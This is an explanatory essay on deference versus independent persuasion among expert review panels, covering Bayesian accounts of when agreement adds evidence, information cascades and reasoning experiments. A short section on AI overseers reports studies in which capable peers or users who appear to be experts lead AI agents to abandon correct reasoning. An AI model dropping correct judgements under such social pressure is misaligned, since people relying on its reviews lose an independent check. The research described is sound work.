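# Deference and independent persuasion among expert reviewers

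## Deferring to an expert and being persuaded by one

In expert review, people with specialised knowledge judge a claim or a piece of work before others rely on it. Journals ask scientists whether a paper deserves publication, funding agencies ask them which proposals to support, and drug regulators ask them whether a medicine works. These bodies often convene a review panel, a group of experts who all judge the same case, and treat the panel's agreement as a sign that its judgement is sound. But panel members usually talk to one another or see one another's scores, and some of them change their minds. How strongly their agreement supports the judgement depends partly on why they did so.

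Suppose Ruth and Omar sit on a panel judging a paper about a new blood test for cancer. A respected statistician on the panel has already voted to accept the paper, arguing that the comparison group is suitable. Ruth votes to accept because the statistician did. Omar has doubts about the comparison group, so he checks the paper's tables, finds that the healthy volunteers match the patients in age and smoking habits, and votes to accept. The two votes look the same in the record. But if the statistician misread the tables, Ruth's vote repeats the mistake, whereas Omar had a chance to catch it.

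Ruth's vote is an example of direct deference ("deference" for short), which means accepting a claim because another person or system accepts it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. Omar's vote is an example of independent persuasion, which means accepting a claim after assessing someone else's evidence and arguments for oneself.

*The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, draws this distinction by defining an expert as epistemically autonomous about a proposition to the extent that the expert's attitude to it "is not directly influenced by other agents' epistemic attitudes". When a colleague supplies evidence or an argument and the expert evaluates it, the colleague's influence is only indirect, because the expert still makes up her own mind. Omar therefore counts as autonomous even if he would have voted the other way had the statistician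 stayed silent. Similarly, a reviewer on a panel is epistemically independent to the degree that her verdict is free of direct influence from other reviewers' verdicts. She can be fully independent after arguing with colleagues for a week, but may not be if she has seen their scores, even if she has never met them.

Dellsén cites older versions of the distinction. Allan Gibbard separated "authority" from "Socratic influence" in 1990, and Richard Foley separated "authority" from "influence" in 2001. The word "authority" fits because a hearer who takes a speaker's word treats the speaker as better placed to settle the matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. A model instruction for criminal juries from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, draws a similar distinction. Under *6.19 Duty to Deliberate*,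 jurors should change their opinion if the discussion persuades them, but should not reach a decision "simply because other jurors think it is right".

The definition is usable for real panels because it applies to one proposition or domain at a time and allows for degrees of autonomy. Dellsén's example is a marine biologist who is autonomous about the hatching of salmon in Iceland, which is possible even if nobody could be autonomous about the whole of marine biology. Similarly, Omar can take the paper's measurements on trust and still decide for himself whether the comparison supports the conclusion. The degree of autonomy corresponds roughly to how likely one expert is to adopt another's attitude. Many reviewers will fall between Ruth and Omar, checking part of an argument and relying on a colleague's reputation for the rest.

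Reviewers may also misjudge whether they deferred to a colleague or were persuaded, because it is easy to confuse following an argument with testing it. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, describes someone learning how the reproduction number of COVID-19, a measure of how readily the disease spreads, depends on the numbers of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered. The learner can understand how these quantities fit together without asking whether the teacher is right. Dellsén uses the example to show that understanding a subject does not require autonomy, but it also applies to panels. A reviewer who can restate a colleague's reasons fluently, and sincerely reports finding them convincing, may still have deferred. A better test is whether the reviewer would have rejected a bad argument from the same colleague for the same conclusion, which a record of votes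 does not show.

### Why ignoring competent colleagues seems irrational

Ruth could defend copying the statistician's vote by saying that the statistician is good at this, probably better than she is, and that copying takes less time than checking the tables. Dellsén points out that for almost any public question, there is someone whose opinion is at least as likely to be correct as the one you would form on your own. Deferring can seem reasonable even among equals. If an expert is undecided about a hypothesis and learns that a trustworthy colleague in the same specialty strongly endorses it, that looks like a reason for her to endorse it too. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker, but on either view she should give the colleague's opinion some weight.

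In *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, Linda Zagzebski (2007) turned this thought into an argument that the ideal of autonomy, as commonly understood, is incoherent. Her target is the epistemic egoist, who gives her own judgement a standing that she denies to other people's. In the passage that Dellsén quotes, Zagzebski argues that a rational egoist trusts herself because she is conscientious, has suitable abilities and is in a suitable position to judge. Other people have these qualities too, some of them to the same degree. To be consistent, she must trust those people as much as she trusts herself, since the mere fact that a judgement is hers is no evidence that it is correct.

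Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that another person's belief always gives one some reason to share it, and a stronger reason if the person formed it conscientiously, but that other considerations can defeat this reason, perhaps easily. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, a reply to Foley and others, does not accept even this much. It rejects the step from self-trust to trust in other people, and holds that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances.

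This objection is strong when the expert is a stranger. It is much weaker for a panel member, because she usually knows her colleagues' training and record, and the agency chose them on that basis.

Dellsén grants that the argument holds for belief but denies that belief is always what we want from experts. This answer relies on a distinction between belief and acceptance that the philosopher Jonathan Cohen drew in 1992. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept something is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context, for instance as a premise when deciding what to do. We can adopt or drop such a policy at will, which is much harder with a belief, and we can accept a claim in one context but not in another. Expert acceptance is what a person treats as true when speaking as an individual expert.

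Suppose a patient asks a doctor for a second opinion. She knows the first doctor's diagnosis, but the symptoms and test results suggest a different disease to her. Because she thinks highly of the first doctor, she may believe, all things considered, that the first diagnosis is probably right. Her job, however, is to set that diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. If she reported her overall belief instead, the patient would in effect hear the first opinion twice. Dellsén compares her to a juror, who must disregard hearsay in reaching a verdict even when it would, and arguably should, influence the juror's private beliefs.

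This benefits the people who consult both the doctor and her colleague, because agreement among more autonomous experts is a more reliable guide to the truth, as Dellsén proves under certain conditions. It doesn't make the doctor herself more likely to be right. If her colleague is equally competent, copying the colleague would serve her just as well. Other considerations can also outweigh the benefit, since autonomous experts may agree less often or take longer to agree.

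I see one practical weakness in

 this study, but four colleagues whom I trust think it sound: a reviewer who puts it that way has reported two things and kept them apart. Some communities encourage the habit. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, an independent impression is a belief that someone forms by a process that excludes deference, while an all-things-considered belief allows for it. The idea seems to go back to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who regretted the lack of an accepted term for what people think "before they factored in the opinions of the others". An impression in this sense can take in other people's reasons, so long as it leaves out the bare fact that they hold the view. People who follow the practice say which of the two they are reporting, and many act on the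 overall belief.

Deferring to an expert is hard to separate in practice from being persuaded by one. A doctor who has heard the first diagnosis can decide not to use it as a premise, but she cannot as easily stop it from affecting which symptoms she looks for or how she reads an ambiguous scan. The surest way to get her own assessment is to ask for it before she hears anyone else's.

### When deference is reasonable

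Nobody could manage without deference. John Hardwig gave the reasons in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985): there is too much relevant evidence, much of it is accessible only to people with long specialised training, and "intellect is too small and life too short".

The case for deferring is strongest where a person cannot assess the evidence at all. Alex Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, gives the example of lay people who study raw climate data without the training to interpret it. Their method is mistaken even if they happen to reach the right answer. The case is also stronger for deferring to a broad consensus than to a single expert. A listener seems entitled to object if one expert asserts something obviously absurd, but it is hard to imagine most of the genuine experts in a field asserting such a thing.

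The same situation arises within panels, since agencies often choose members from different fields. A cardiologist on a drug panel who cannot evaluate a statistical model does well to defer to the statistician about it. The panel then has only one assessment of the model, no matter how many members vote as though it were correct. The statistician's authority also covers only the statistics. Whether a drug's benefit justifies its risks is partly a question of values, and experts who claim special authority over such questions commit what Worsnip, borrowing a phrase from Nathan Ballantyne, calls "epistemic trespassing".

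Dellsén holds that thinking for oneself has this social value only when the thinker is someone others might consult. In ordinary life, most of us can copy an expert's view of a cancer test without harming anyone, because nobody will treat our view as further evidence. But an editor will count Ruth's vote on the panel, and may take it for a separate assessment.

Worsnip raises a difficulty for arguments of this kind. Even if widespread deference harms a community in the long run, it is controversial whether that harm affects what any individual should believe, because many philosophers think only the evidence for a claim can settle that. The difficulty is less serious for votes. Reviewers vote as part of a role, and the agency that created the role can ask them to vote on whatever terms make their votes most useful, while leaving them free to believe what they like.

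### How a review panel works

Most panels go through separate assessment, discussion, a vote and a report. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, run panels of this kind called study sections. At least three reviewers assess each application before the meeting and give it a preliminary score from 1, the best, to 9, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a page from the NIH's neurology institute (NINDS). Under the NIH's *Reviewer Orientation* (2009), reviewers upload their own critiques and scores before reading those of the others. The preliminary scores help to determine which applications the panel discusses. At the meeting, according to the NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025), the assigned reviewers first state their preliminary scores. One of them then takes three or four minutes to describe the application and the issues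 behind the score, and the next has two or three minutes to add to this. Pier et al. (2016) report that the chair then opens the discussion to the whole panel and sums up, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and then every member registers a score. A written summary statement follows.

The first stage protects reviewers' independent judgment, and the discussion lets them persuade one another, but the procedure also leaves room for deference. Members hear three scores before they hear the reasons for them, and they hear three final scores just before they record their own. Members who did not review the application in advance have only a short discussion to go on, so some deference is probably unavoidable. The score sheet does not show whether the discussion persuaded a member or the member went along with the assigned reviewers.

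### Two questions about AI overseers

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks work done by people or other AI systems, or helps people check it. These two arrangements raise separate questions about independence.

How an AI system should advise human reviewers, and how much weight they should give its verdict, depend partly on what it takes to be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts views that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons with views that require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. A system that produces accurate scores without reasons could qualify only on the second kind of view. The same work treats authority as relative to the person deferring, so one system could be an authority for a newcomer to a field but not for a specialist. Accuracy alone may not settle how much weight a verdict deserves.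 *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that better signals from AI "do not, by themselves, justify unconstrained decision influence", and that consequential judgements should stay open to challenge and reversal whoever makes them. A designer's practical choices include whether reviewers see the system's verdict, its reasons or both, and whether they see them before or after forming a view.

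Researchers have begun to use the philosophers' terms to study how AI reviewers should treat one another's verdicts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) includes an analysis of conversations within teams of AI agents that draws on the distinction between testimony as evidence to integrate and testimony as authority to defer to. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) isolates the effect of a peer's message by comparing an agent's decision with the one it reaches alone using the same amount of computation. The earlier studies it collects suggest that capable peers, or users who appear to be experts, can lead an agent to abandon correct reasoning, and that teams left to organise themselves may give too little weight to members known to be expert. Designers of AI panels have more control than the chair of a human panel. They can pass on the arguments without the verdicts, or run the same reviewer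 with and without a colleague's message.

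## Theory: when a second expert's agreement adds evidence

An editor who receives three votes to accept a paper needs to know how much more evidence they provide than one vote would. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) works out an answer to a closely related problem, that of a layperson who must choose between two rival experts, one of whom has more supporters. Counting supporters can mislead, because a guru's followers may believe whatever he believes. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from four people learns little from the last three if they are all repeating the same story. Some formal models of consensus don't account for this. In one by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, as Goldman reads it, you move your opinion towards that of everyone you regard as better than a random device, so a leader with many clones shifts your opinion more than a leader with few.

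Goldman's argument uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert accepts it, and Y the event that the second expert accepts it. The weight of the first expert's acceptance is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would accept the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would accept it if it were false:

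P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. When both experts accept, the ratio becomes

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given that the first has happened. The ratio therefore splits into two factors:

( P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) ) × ( P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H) )

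The left-hand factor measures the evidence from the first expert's opinion alone. The right-hand factor measures everything the second expert adds, by comparing how likely he is to agree with her when she is right with how likely he is to agree with her when she is wrong.

A blind follower always agrees with the first expert. Both probabilities in the right-hand factor are then 1, so the factor is 1 and the second vote gives the editor no new evidence. This is true even though the follower is exactly as accurate as the first expert, since they always give the same answer.

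His agreement also adds no evidence if he follows her only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when she is right than when she is wrong. Whether he joins her on 80% of occasions or 40%, the two probabilities are still equal and cancel. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. He copies his neighbour Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad will get most of the questions right, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers. But someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six, which is not evidence about the correct answer.

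A second expert's acceptance, then, adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach his conclusion without relying on the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments or two witnesses see the same event from different places. Or he may listen to her case, think of objections she never considered, find that they fail, and agree. Either way, he was in a position to reject the claim even though she had accepted it. The second way is independent persuasion, and under Goldman's formula it adds evidence even if the two experts have discussed the claim.

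### A worked example

Suppose the editor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the paper's claim is true. The statistician on the panel accepts such a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so it raises the editor's odds from 1 to about 2.67, a probability of 0.73. The table gives the editor's probability after a second expert has also voted.

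| Second expert | Chance of joining her if the claim is true | Chance of joining her if it is false | Right-hand factor | Probability if he accepts | Probability if he rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | (never happens) |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Critical listener | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Conditionally independent expert | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

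Ruth, who voted to accept because the statistician did, is the blind follower, and Omar, who checked the comparison group himself, is the critical listener. Omar's agreement adds less evidence than that of an expert who never heard the statistician, because in this example she persuades him half the time when she is wrong. But if hearing her reasons helped him find their flaws, so that he agreed with probability 0.95 when she was right and only 0.3 when she was wrong, the editor would reach 0.89, slightly more than with the isolated expert. A reviewer's agreement adds the most evidence under whichever arrangement makes it depend most strongly on the truth, and only experiments can show whether that is isolation or discussion.

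The last column shows that Omar's refusal to agree would lower the editor's probability to 0.35. The isolated expert's rejection would lower it less, because Omar would have heard the case for acceptance and found it unconvincing. The editor can never get this kind of warning from Ruth.

The isolated expert in the table is conditionally independent of the statistician, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, her vote carries no further information about his. The two are not statistically independent, because her vote does carry information about his when the truth is unknown. Before anyone votes, the editor should expect him to accept with probability 0.55. After the statistician accepts, the editor should raise this to 0.66, because the claim is now more likely to be true and the isolated expert tends to accept true claims. Goldman, who credits the point to Richard Jeffrey, notes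 that any two experts with even slight reliability will fail the test of statistical independence. Correlated votes therefore don't prove that reviewers have copied one another. Two reviewers who aren't fully conditionally independent can also give the editor more than one vote's worth of evidence, as Omar and the statistician do.

An editor who knows nothing about how the reviewers reached their views must decide how far to assume conditional independence. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to another's, given the truth, until we have evidence that it is relevant. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field have often learned from the same teachers or leading figures, even if they have never influenced each other directly, and a layperson can reasonably suspect this.

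Experts' agreement can add no evidence even when they had no common teacher. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by watching how it struts. Each of them may have discovered this method alone. It is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all judge a bird to be male, the probability that it is male is 0.9, the same as if only one of them had looked. These people are fully epistemically independent, since nobody's verdict influenced anyone else's, but their errors are perfectly correlated.

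Under the test Barnett proposes, a second opinion adds nothing if we could have been certain, before knowing what either person concluded, that the second would agree with the first. The test covers both the copier and the chicken watchers, and it also applies to groups. A committee chair who always votes with the majority of three colleagues may be more reliable than any of them, but the chair's vote adds no evidence for anyone who has seen the other three.

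### Can a follower's vote be evidence?

The philosopher David Coady replied to Goldman in 2006 that even people who merely reflect an expert's view can strengthen the case for it. In *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a survey of the dispute, Alves and Posselt trace the disagreement to Goldman's assumption that once we know an expert accepts a claim, learning that a follower also accepts it doesn't change the claim's probability. Coady objects that these probabilities measure how reasonable it is to believe something on the evidence we have, and that the existence of a follower can itself be evidence. Suppose a meteorologist forecasts a cold day, and several sensible people who know his record believe him. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their trust gives an outsider a reason to trust him too.

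Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Suppose most climate scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet were relying on a few colleagues, while each of the dissenters had studied the evidence alone. A layperson could still reasonably side with the majority, because climate scientists are well placed to tell which of their colleagues know what they are talking about.

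A variation on the worked example shows how much of this is right. Suppose the editor doesn't know how good the statistician is, and thinks she is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong statistician accepts true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, while a weak one accepts them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. These average to the 0.8 and 0.3 used before, so the statistician's vote to accept still raises the editor's probability to 0.73. Ruth does not open the paper, but she has worked with the statistician. She copies the statistician's vote with probability 0.9 if the statistician is strong and 0.3 if the statistician is weak. When Ruth copies the vote to accept, the editor's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.81.

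Coady is therefore right that people who never examine a claim can add evidence for it, but this doesn't conflict with Goldman's formula. From the editor's point of view, Ruth has a 0.64 chance of joining the statistician in accepting the claim if it is true and only a 0.40 chance if it is false, because a statistician who has accepted a true claim is more likely to be a strong one. So Ruth's vote discriminates between true and false claims, although she never looks at the paper. If the editor already knew how good the statistician was, Ruth's chance of copying her would be the same whether the claim was true or false, and her vote would add no evidence. The dispute is about whose probabilities go into the formula, and Goldman asks what the layperson has reason to believe.

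Barnett, answering a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey, adds that in such cases the evidence comes from the follower's assessment of the expert and not from the agreement. If the editor already knows that Ruth rates the statistician highly, the editor reaches 0.81 as soon as the statistician votes, and Ruth's own vote adds no further evidence.

Evidence of this kind also has a limit. However many colleagues vouch for the statistician by copying her, they can show at most that she is strong, and a strong statistician's acceptance raises the editor's confidence only to 0.90. Enough further experts who examine the claim separately, and whose errors are independent, can bring the editor arbitrarily close to certainty. On a review panel, copying probably adds little, since the agency has usually checked its members' qualifications before appointing them. Coady's argument is more useful to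 a member of the public who has no other way of telling good experts from bad.

Coady extends the argument to rumours, arguing that people tend to pass on only those they find plausible, so a rumour gains support as it spreads. Alexandra doubts this. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so, but workers have a stake in the truth and know which colleagues are reliable. In a group with shared false beliefs, a rumour that fits those beliefs will seem plausible to everyone who hears it. The medieval slander that Jews murdered Christian children, for example, seemed plausible to anti-Semitic communities. The same danger exists in a scientific field whose members judge one another's competence by whether they hold the accepted view.

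### Dellsén's proof and Wright's reply

An outsider can use Goldman's formula to judge how much evidence one more vote adds. Dellsén wanted a general proof that autonomy makes a group's agreement more reliable. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known theorem about independent voters, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. This doesn't supply the proof, because Dellsén needed to vary the degree of independence, which the theorem holds fixed while varying the size of the group.

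Dellsén measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts in a group accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. If two experts each accept 55% of claims and are statistically independent, they will both accept about 30%, and the measure is 1. If one blindly follows the other, they will both accept 55%, and the measure is about 1.8. He treats a lower figure as greater autonomy.

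The proof compares a more autonomous group, A, with a less autonomous group, B, and makes two assumptions to keep the comparison fair. Each expert in A has a counterpart in B who is equally likely to accept the claim. And if the claim is true, the two groups are equally likely to agree on it. Since the individuals match but B's members depend more on one another, B will reach unanimous acceptance more often overall. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a unanimously accepted claim is true is

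P(H) × P(all accept | H) / P(all accept)

By the second assumption, the numerator is the same for both groups. The denominator is smaller for A, so the fraction is larger for A, and A's agreement is stronger evidence.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but argues that the result depends entirely on the second assumption. Group B agrees more often than group A. If B is no more likely than A to agree on truths, all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods, so its agreement is weaker evidence. But one could just as well assume that the two groups are equally likely to agree on falsehoods. The extra agreement would then all be on truths, and the same algebra would prove that B, the less autonomous group, is more reliable.

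Dependence between two experts can make their agreement weaker or stronger evidence, depending on whether it leads them to accept more false claims together or more true ones. In the worked example, two conditionally independent experts each accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they both accept 64% of true claims and 9% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, a claim they both accept has a 0.88 probability of being true. Now take a more dependent pair with the same individual acceptance rates, who both accept 42% of all claims rather than 36.5%. If they still both accept 64% of true claims, they must both accept 20% of false ones, and the probability falls to 0.76. If they still both accept 9% of false claims, they must both accept 75% of true ones, and the probability rises to 0.89.

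Dellsén defends his assumption by saying that a group more likely to agree on the truth might simply be more knowledgeable, which would spoil the comparison. Wright answers that dependent groups agree more about everything, so agreeing more about truths is no sign that they know more. For example, the blind follower and his leader both accept a true claim 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the independent pair, although he knows nothing that she doesn't. Wright suggests fairer ways of holding expertise equal, such as matching individual experts on how often they accept true claims or on how reliable their acceptance is, but Dellsén's conclusion follows from neither.

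Dellsén also offers a weaker assumption, which allows the less autonomous group to agree on truths more often, provided that its extra dependence is even greater. The blind follower and his leader satisfy it. But once the individuals in the two groups match, this condition only restates the conclusion. It picks out the dependent groups whose agreement is less reliable but gives no reason to expect that dependent groups will usually be like that.

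In correspondence with Wright, Dellsén replied that the comparison concerns only groups that have already agreed, so it doesn't matter that dependence might have helped one of them reach a correct agreement. But how much evidence an agreement provides depends on how often the group would agree if the claim were true and how often it would agree if the claim were false. Dellsén therefore still needs a reason to think that dependence raises false agreement by a larger proportion than true agreement.

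### Critical triangulation

Wright's second objection is that autonomy differs from probabilistic independence. Suppose Jill explains to Iris why a rival hypothesis must be wrong, using facts that Iris already knew but had never put together. Iris checks the argument and accepts Jill's hypothesis. Their verdicts are no longer probabilistically independent, although Iris has thought for herself throughout. They may also be more reliable together than apart, since neither could have ruled out every alternative alone.

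Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because of a mechanism called critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that brings a wider range of relevant critical viewpoints to a hypothesis is less likely to accept it in error. If Iris accepts a claim on Jill's word, she doesn't use her own skills and knowledge to check it, and she may have been the only person on the panel who could have spotted a mistake.

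The argument holds only if the experts within each group differ in skills and knowledge. Ten identical experts who think for themselves are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. The groups being compared must also have the same spread of skills and differ only in how far their members use those skills. Under these conditions, the less autonomous group is more likely to agree on a falsehood. By the same reasoning, a panel judging the effect of a policy on unemployment should gain from having a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist instead of three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve.

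This conclusion is weaker than the one Dellsén wanted, because a group can avoid false agreement by rarely agreeing at all. Suppose a blind follower and his leader both accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while a pair who disagree more often both accept 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The second pair agree on fewer false claims, but if true and false claims are equally common, a claim they both accept has a 0.67 probability of being true, compared with 0.73 for the follower and his leader. Autonomy makes agreement more reliable only if it reduces false agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement overall. Wright thinks this is plausible where each expert's perspective tracks the truth, but presents it as a claim about how groups reason, which no formal proof can establish.

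### Information cascades

Reviewers can lose the benefit of one another's knowledge even when each reasons well. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how people who act in sequence can sensibly ignore what they know and copy those before them, a pattern called an information cascade.

Suppose eleven reviewers vote in turn on a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private signal, such as an impression from reading the paper, that is right two-thirds of the time. They can see earlier votes but not the signals behind them, and they follow their own signal when the evidence is tied.

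The first reviewer votes with her signal. So does the second, because if his signal contradicts her vote, the two cancel out and he follows his own. Suppose both vote to accept, but the third reviewer's signal favours rejection. Each signal doubles or halves the odds, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of the claim, and she votes to accept. She would have done so whatever her signal was, so her vote gives the fourth reviewer no evidence. He faces the same choice she did, so he and everyone after him also accept.

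If the first two reviewers disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. Each new pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right, a 1/9 chance of both being wrong and a 4/9 chance of splitting. The cascade starts with the first pair that agrees, so it is wrong one time in five. A longer queue does not reduce this error rate. If the eleven reviewers voted simultaneously, each following their own signal, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be wrong less than once in a thousand.

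The third reviewer is a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense, although she is neither lazy nor servile. An editor who sees eleven votes to accept has evidence from only two signals, which makes the claim 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. If the editor treated the votes as eleven independent assessments, she would put the odds at 2,048 to 1. The effective number of reviewers, meaning the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much evidence, is two.

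The cascade forms because reviewers see earlier verdicts without the evidence behind them. It rests on little evidence, so it is easy to break. If one later reviewer reveals that her own reading of the paper went against the claim, the next reviewer with an unfavourable signal faces a tie and votes to reject. Reporting probabilities instead of votes would also help, since the third reviewer would report a lower probability if her signal was unfavourable. If every reviewer shared her signal, the last would have all eleven and would err no more often than the majority in a simultaneous vote.

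### When experts want to look competent

*Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) models experts who want to appear competent, unlike the reviewers in a cascade, who want to be right. It asks whether the experts should talk to one another before giving advice. A decision-maker consults two experts about a question with two possible answers, one of which she already thinks is more likely. Each expert is either good or bad at the job but doesn't know which, and receives a private signal that is more often right if the expert is good. Once the truth comes out, the decision-maker judges each expert's ability by the advice she received.

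If the experts advise separately, as journal referees do, each wants to have recommended the answer that proves right. They report their signals honestly when the decision-maker's initial opinion is weaker evidence than a signal. If that opinion is stronger evidence, even an expert whose signal points the other way expects the decision-maker's favoured answer to prove right and recommends it, so the advice is worthless.

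If the experts talk first and submit a joint report, they have no reason to deceive each other, because neither gains when the other looks bad. Two signals against the favoured answer may together outweigh an initial opinion that neither could outweigh alone, in which case the experts are willing to report them. But if their signals conflict, the signals cancel out and the experts still think the favoured answer is more likely, so they would rather not reveal that one of them had a signal against it. In the equilibrium that exists for the widest range of initial opinions, the decision-maker learns only whether both signals went against the favoured answer.

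So exchange does harm when the decision-maker is initially very uncertain and helps when she is fairly confident. With signals that are right two times in three, separate advice is better when her initial confidence in the favoured answer is at most 0.67. Between 0.67 and about 0.76, a joint report is better. Above that, she learns nothing from either arrangement.

Suppose a decision-maker starts with a probability of 0.4 that a drug works. Separate advice raises it to 0.73 if both experts' signals are favourable, leaves it at 0.4 if they conflict and lowers it to 0.14 if both are unfavourable. A joint report raises it to 0.73 if both signals are favourable and otherwise lowers it to 0.29, because she can't tell conflicting signals from two unfavourable ones. If she starts at 0.3, separate advice leaves the probability at 0.3, while a joint report raises it to 0.63 or lowers it to 0.21.

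In this model, the harm comes from a joint report that hides disagreement, and no expert defers to a colleague. Catonini and colleagues compare such a report to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, when the final recommendation concealed some experts' doubts. The model also leaves out much of what makes discussion useful, since its experts exchange signals but do not test arguments or find mistakes in each other's reasoning. It also assumes that the truth becomes known, which may never happen for a rejected grant proposal.

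Exchange among experts is more useful in larger groups. As the number of experts grows, a joint report becomes more accurate, and it becomes informative even when the decision-maker starts out nearly certain. But separate advice remains worthless whenever her initial opinion is stronger than a single signal, however many experts she asks.

The better arrangement also depends on the decision. If the regulator in the example can only approve or reject the drug, and both mistakes are equally bad, she loses nothing from a joint report when she starts at 0.4, because she would approve only after two favourable signals either way. Separate advice is more useful if she can also order another trial, because she then needs to know whether the experts disagree.

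## Laboratory experiments: arguments compared with bare opinions

Goldman's formula depends on how much more often people join a colleague who is right than one who is wrong, and laboratory experiments can measure this directly. The experimenter knows the right answer and can randomly assign participants to learn another person's verdict, the reasons for it, or both.

Many of these experiments use puzzles. In the Wason selection task, for example, people say which cards they must turn over to test a rule. 10% to 20% of people solve it alone, compared with 70% to 80% after discussing it in small groups. Good arguments might explain the improvement, or people who solve the puzzle may be surer of themselves and the others may follow whoever sounds most certain. A 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek gave some support to the second explanation. Of the twelve pairs in which the more confident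 member had an easy maths problem wrong, seven adopted the wrong answer.

### Arguments or confidence?

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball, given that it is $1 cheaper than the bat. The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, without tone of voice or phrases like "it's obvious" to show how confident its author was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. None switched in the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an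 argument for the wrong one.

A second experiment put a harder puzzle to 215 people online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say that we cannot tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Of the 166 people who said that we cannot tell, 65 switched to the right answer after reading one argument for it, and 62 of those could then justify it correctly. The more confident half were no less likely to switch than the less confident half (42% against 36%).

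One follow-up experiment tested whether people would reject a bad argument for "yes", which someone who was merely deferring would not do. Trouche and colleagues showed participants the same arguments as before but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer. Only one of the 26 people with the right answer switched to "yes", compared with 21 of 50 people when the argument was valid.

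Confidence has more chance to influence people face to face, so the next experiment used live discussion. Ninety-eight students in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, tried the Paul and Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among those in the analysis, the success rate rose from 22% alone to 63% in groups. In eleven groups, at least one member had already found the answer. All eleven adopted it, including four in which the most confident member had been wrong. The analysis excluded one group that had rejected a member's correct answer on the grounds that some people, such as widowers, are not clearly either married or unmarried.

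The students then worked alone on two new puzzles, which tested whether they had understood the first. Of the 55 whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 may have gone along with their group without following the argument, or followed it but been unable to apply it to new puzzles. So even when a group unanimously settles on the answer with the best argument, some members may have deferred.

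### Why puzzles favour persuasion

Psychologists call a problem intellective if people can prove its answer within a system they all accept, such as arithmetic. Laughlin and Ellis, whom Trouche and colleagues follow, set out conditions for such a proof to succeed in a group. The listeners must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who finds it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. When these conditions hold, listeners can check each step themselves, so it hardly matters who is speaking.

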